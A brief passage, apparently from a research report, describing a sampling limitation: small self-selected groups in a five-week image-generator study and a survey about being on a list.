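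These groups are small and chose to take part. People who want nothing to do with AI are unlikely to sign up for five weeks with an image generator, and people with the most to fear from being on a list are unlikely to answer a survey about it.
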